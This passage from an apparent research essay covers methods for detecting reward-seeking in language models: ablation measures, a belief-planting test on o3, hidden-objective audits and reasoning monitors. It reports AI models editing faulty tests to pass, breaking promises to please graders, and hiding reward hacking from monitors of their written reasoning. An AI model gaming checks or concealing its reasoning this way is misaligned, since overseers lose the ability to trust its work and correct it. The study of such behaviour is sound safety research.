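It can also miss drives that overlap. Suppose a coding agent has one drive to pass tests and another to please its grader, and either is enough to make it edit a faulty test 90 per cent of the time. Removing only one drive changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero. Removing both cuts the rate to 10 per cent, which gives the pair an influence of 1.76. The maze network may have had similar redundancy, since parts of it beyond the eleven edited channels also seemed to track the cheese.

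Finally, the number doesn't measure which outcome a component favours, so researchers still have to work that out. A computation that makes the robot reach for litter could have the same influence as one that stops it from reaching. *The behavioral selection model* presents the formula as an illustration and warns that removing weights or directions may not correspond to removing anything meaningful.

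Internal methods are harder to fool on purpose, because a model probably can't control the individual numbers that produce its writing the way it can control the writing itself. A probe may still fail by accident, for instance if it learned a coincidence in the examples researchers used to build it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The contrastive belief test, which found growing reward-seeking in o3, uses much the same logic as devaluation. Adams and Dickinson changed the value of an outcome to see whether the action changed, while Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed its grader would reward. If the model's behaviour shifts to match the belief, it was acting at least partly to satisfy the grader.

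The researchers trained the models on invented articles, memos and style guides, about 4,600 for each set of beliefs. The documents described what graders and others liked but never showed an AI system acting on it, so that the models couldn't just imitate an example. The researchers chose this over stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or take it for a test. In one case, GPT-5.5 took it for a test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

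Early versions of the test changed only one belief at a time and failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. So a change in behaviour after the model learned about one authority didn't reveal which authority it cared about.

This is why the final test sets the grader against another authority and reverses their preferences in the second copy:

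gap = R(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other wants f)

R is how often the copy does f. In the test with the promise to a supervisor, f is breaking the promise, and the other authority is OpenAI's leadership:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

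Differences in percentage points can be misleading near 0 or 100 per cent, where a rate can't go much lower or higher, so the researchers mostly compared odds. The odds of breaking the promise are 87 to 13 in one late copy and 9 to 91 in the other, so they differ by a factor of about 68. For the early version, the odds differ by a factor of about 2.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of GPT-OSS 120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified which authority each copy was trained to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it also means that the test picks up preferences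 left over from before the training.

A gap of zero would be hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the test worked, and models didn't always recall the new beliefs during complicated tasks. A future model might also notice that someone had planted a belief. Because the test compares only the authorities the researchers chose, it can't rule out a stronger attachment to something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models.

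### One hidden objective or a list of habits?

Samuel Marks and colleagues used invented documents in a related way in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to Højmark and colleagues, Marks's team gave models beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models then behaved accordingly.

An auditor who doesn't know how such a model was made might notice that it puts chocolate in recipes, ends poems with a comment about the poem and recommends films when nobody asked. If the model does all three because it expects reward models to score them highly, it has one objective and three beliefs about how to achieve it, though the auditor could easily list them as three odd drives.

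The two explanations predict different behavior when the model learns something new about reward models. If it reads that reward models also give higher scores to answers with a proverb, a model with one objective should start adding proverbs, although nobody has ever rewarded it for one, while a model with three separate habits should not. If it then learns that reward models no longer give higher scores for chocolate, the model with one objective should stop adding chocolate, while the model with separate habits should continue.

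If a model acts on preferences it has only read about, this therefore suggests a single objective. The evidence isn't conclusive, because documents that repeatedly mention AI systems and chocolate together could create the habit directly. The o3 results make that explanation less likely, since the documents in that test didn't describe any model's behaviour. Results for o3 on three unrelated matters of coding style also correlated strongly, which separate habits would not explain.

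A model that seeks reward in some situations could still follow habits in others. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, and allow that a model might think about graders when it programs but rely on simple rules of thumb in conversation. An audit of only its programming would find one objective and miss the several rules that an audit of its conversations might find.

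### When looking for a drive helps to hide it

A model's written reasoning is the easiest place to look for its motives, but it is incomplete. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model took such an action without reasoning openly about the grader.

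Training can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run in which the scoring also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacking cases in which the model didn't mention the hacking rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

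If hacks increased in proportion to those signs, from 100 to 126, silent hacks increased from about 11 to 46. Someone counting only suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the scoring did not have access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning probably caused the increase in silent hacks.

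Redwood Research expects the same problem with tests of behaviour. In one kind of honest test, developers give a system real control over its own training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The test works only if the system believes its control is real. If developers then train the system not to take the reward, it may learn only to distrust such offers. Developers can avoid this by keeping some tests out of training, but they then have to accept what those tests find. A company racing its competitors may prefer to train the system until it stops showing the warning sign.

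All these methods also start from a guess about what to look for. Researchers build a probe for grader awareness because they already suspect it, and they choose which beliefs to plant. Traits that nobody tests for can go unnoticed. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning shows. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

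Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The method could help explain where a drive came from, once someone has identified the trait and can count how often it appears. To find drives that nobody has thought of, researchers could search for any internal pattern whose influence on actions grows during training, then try to identify what it favours. Most of what they found would probably be new skills and knowledge, which also change what a model does.
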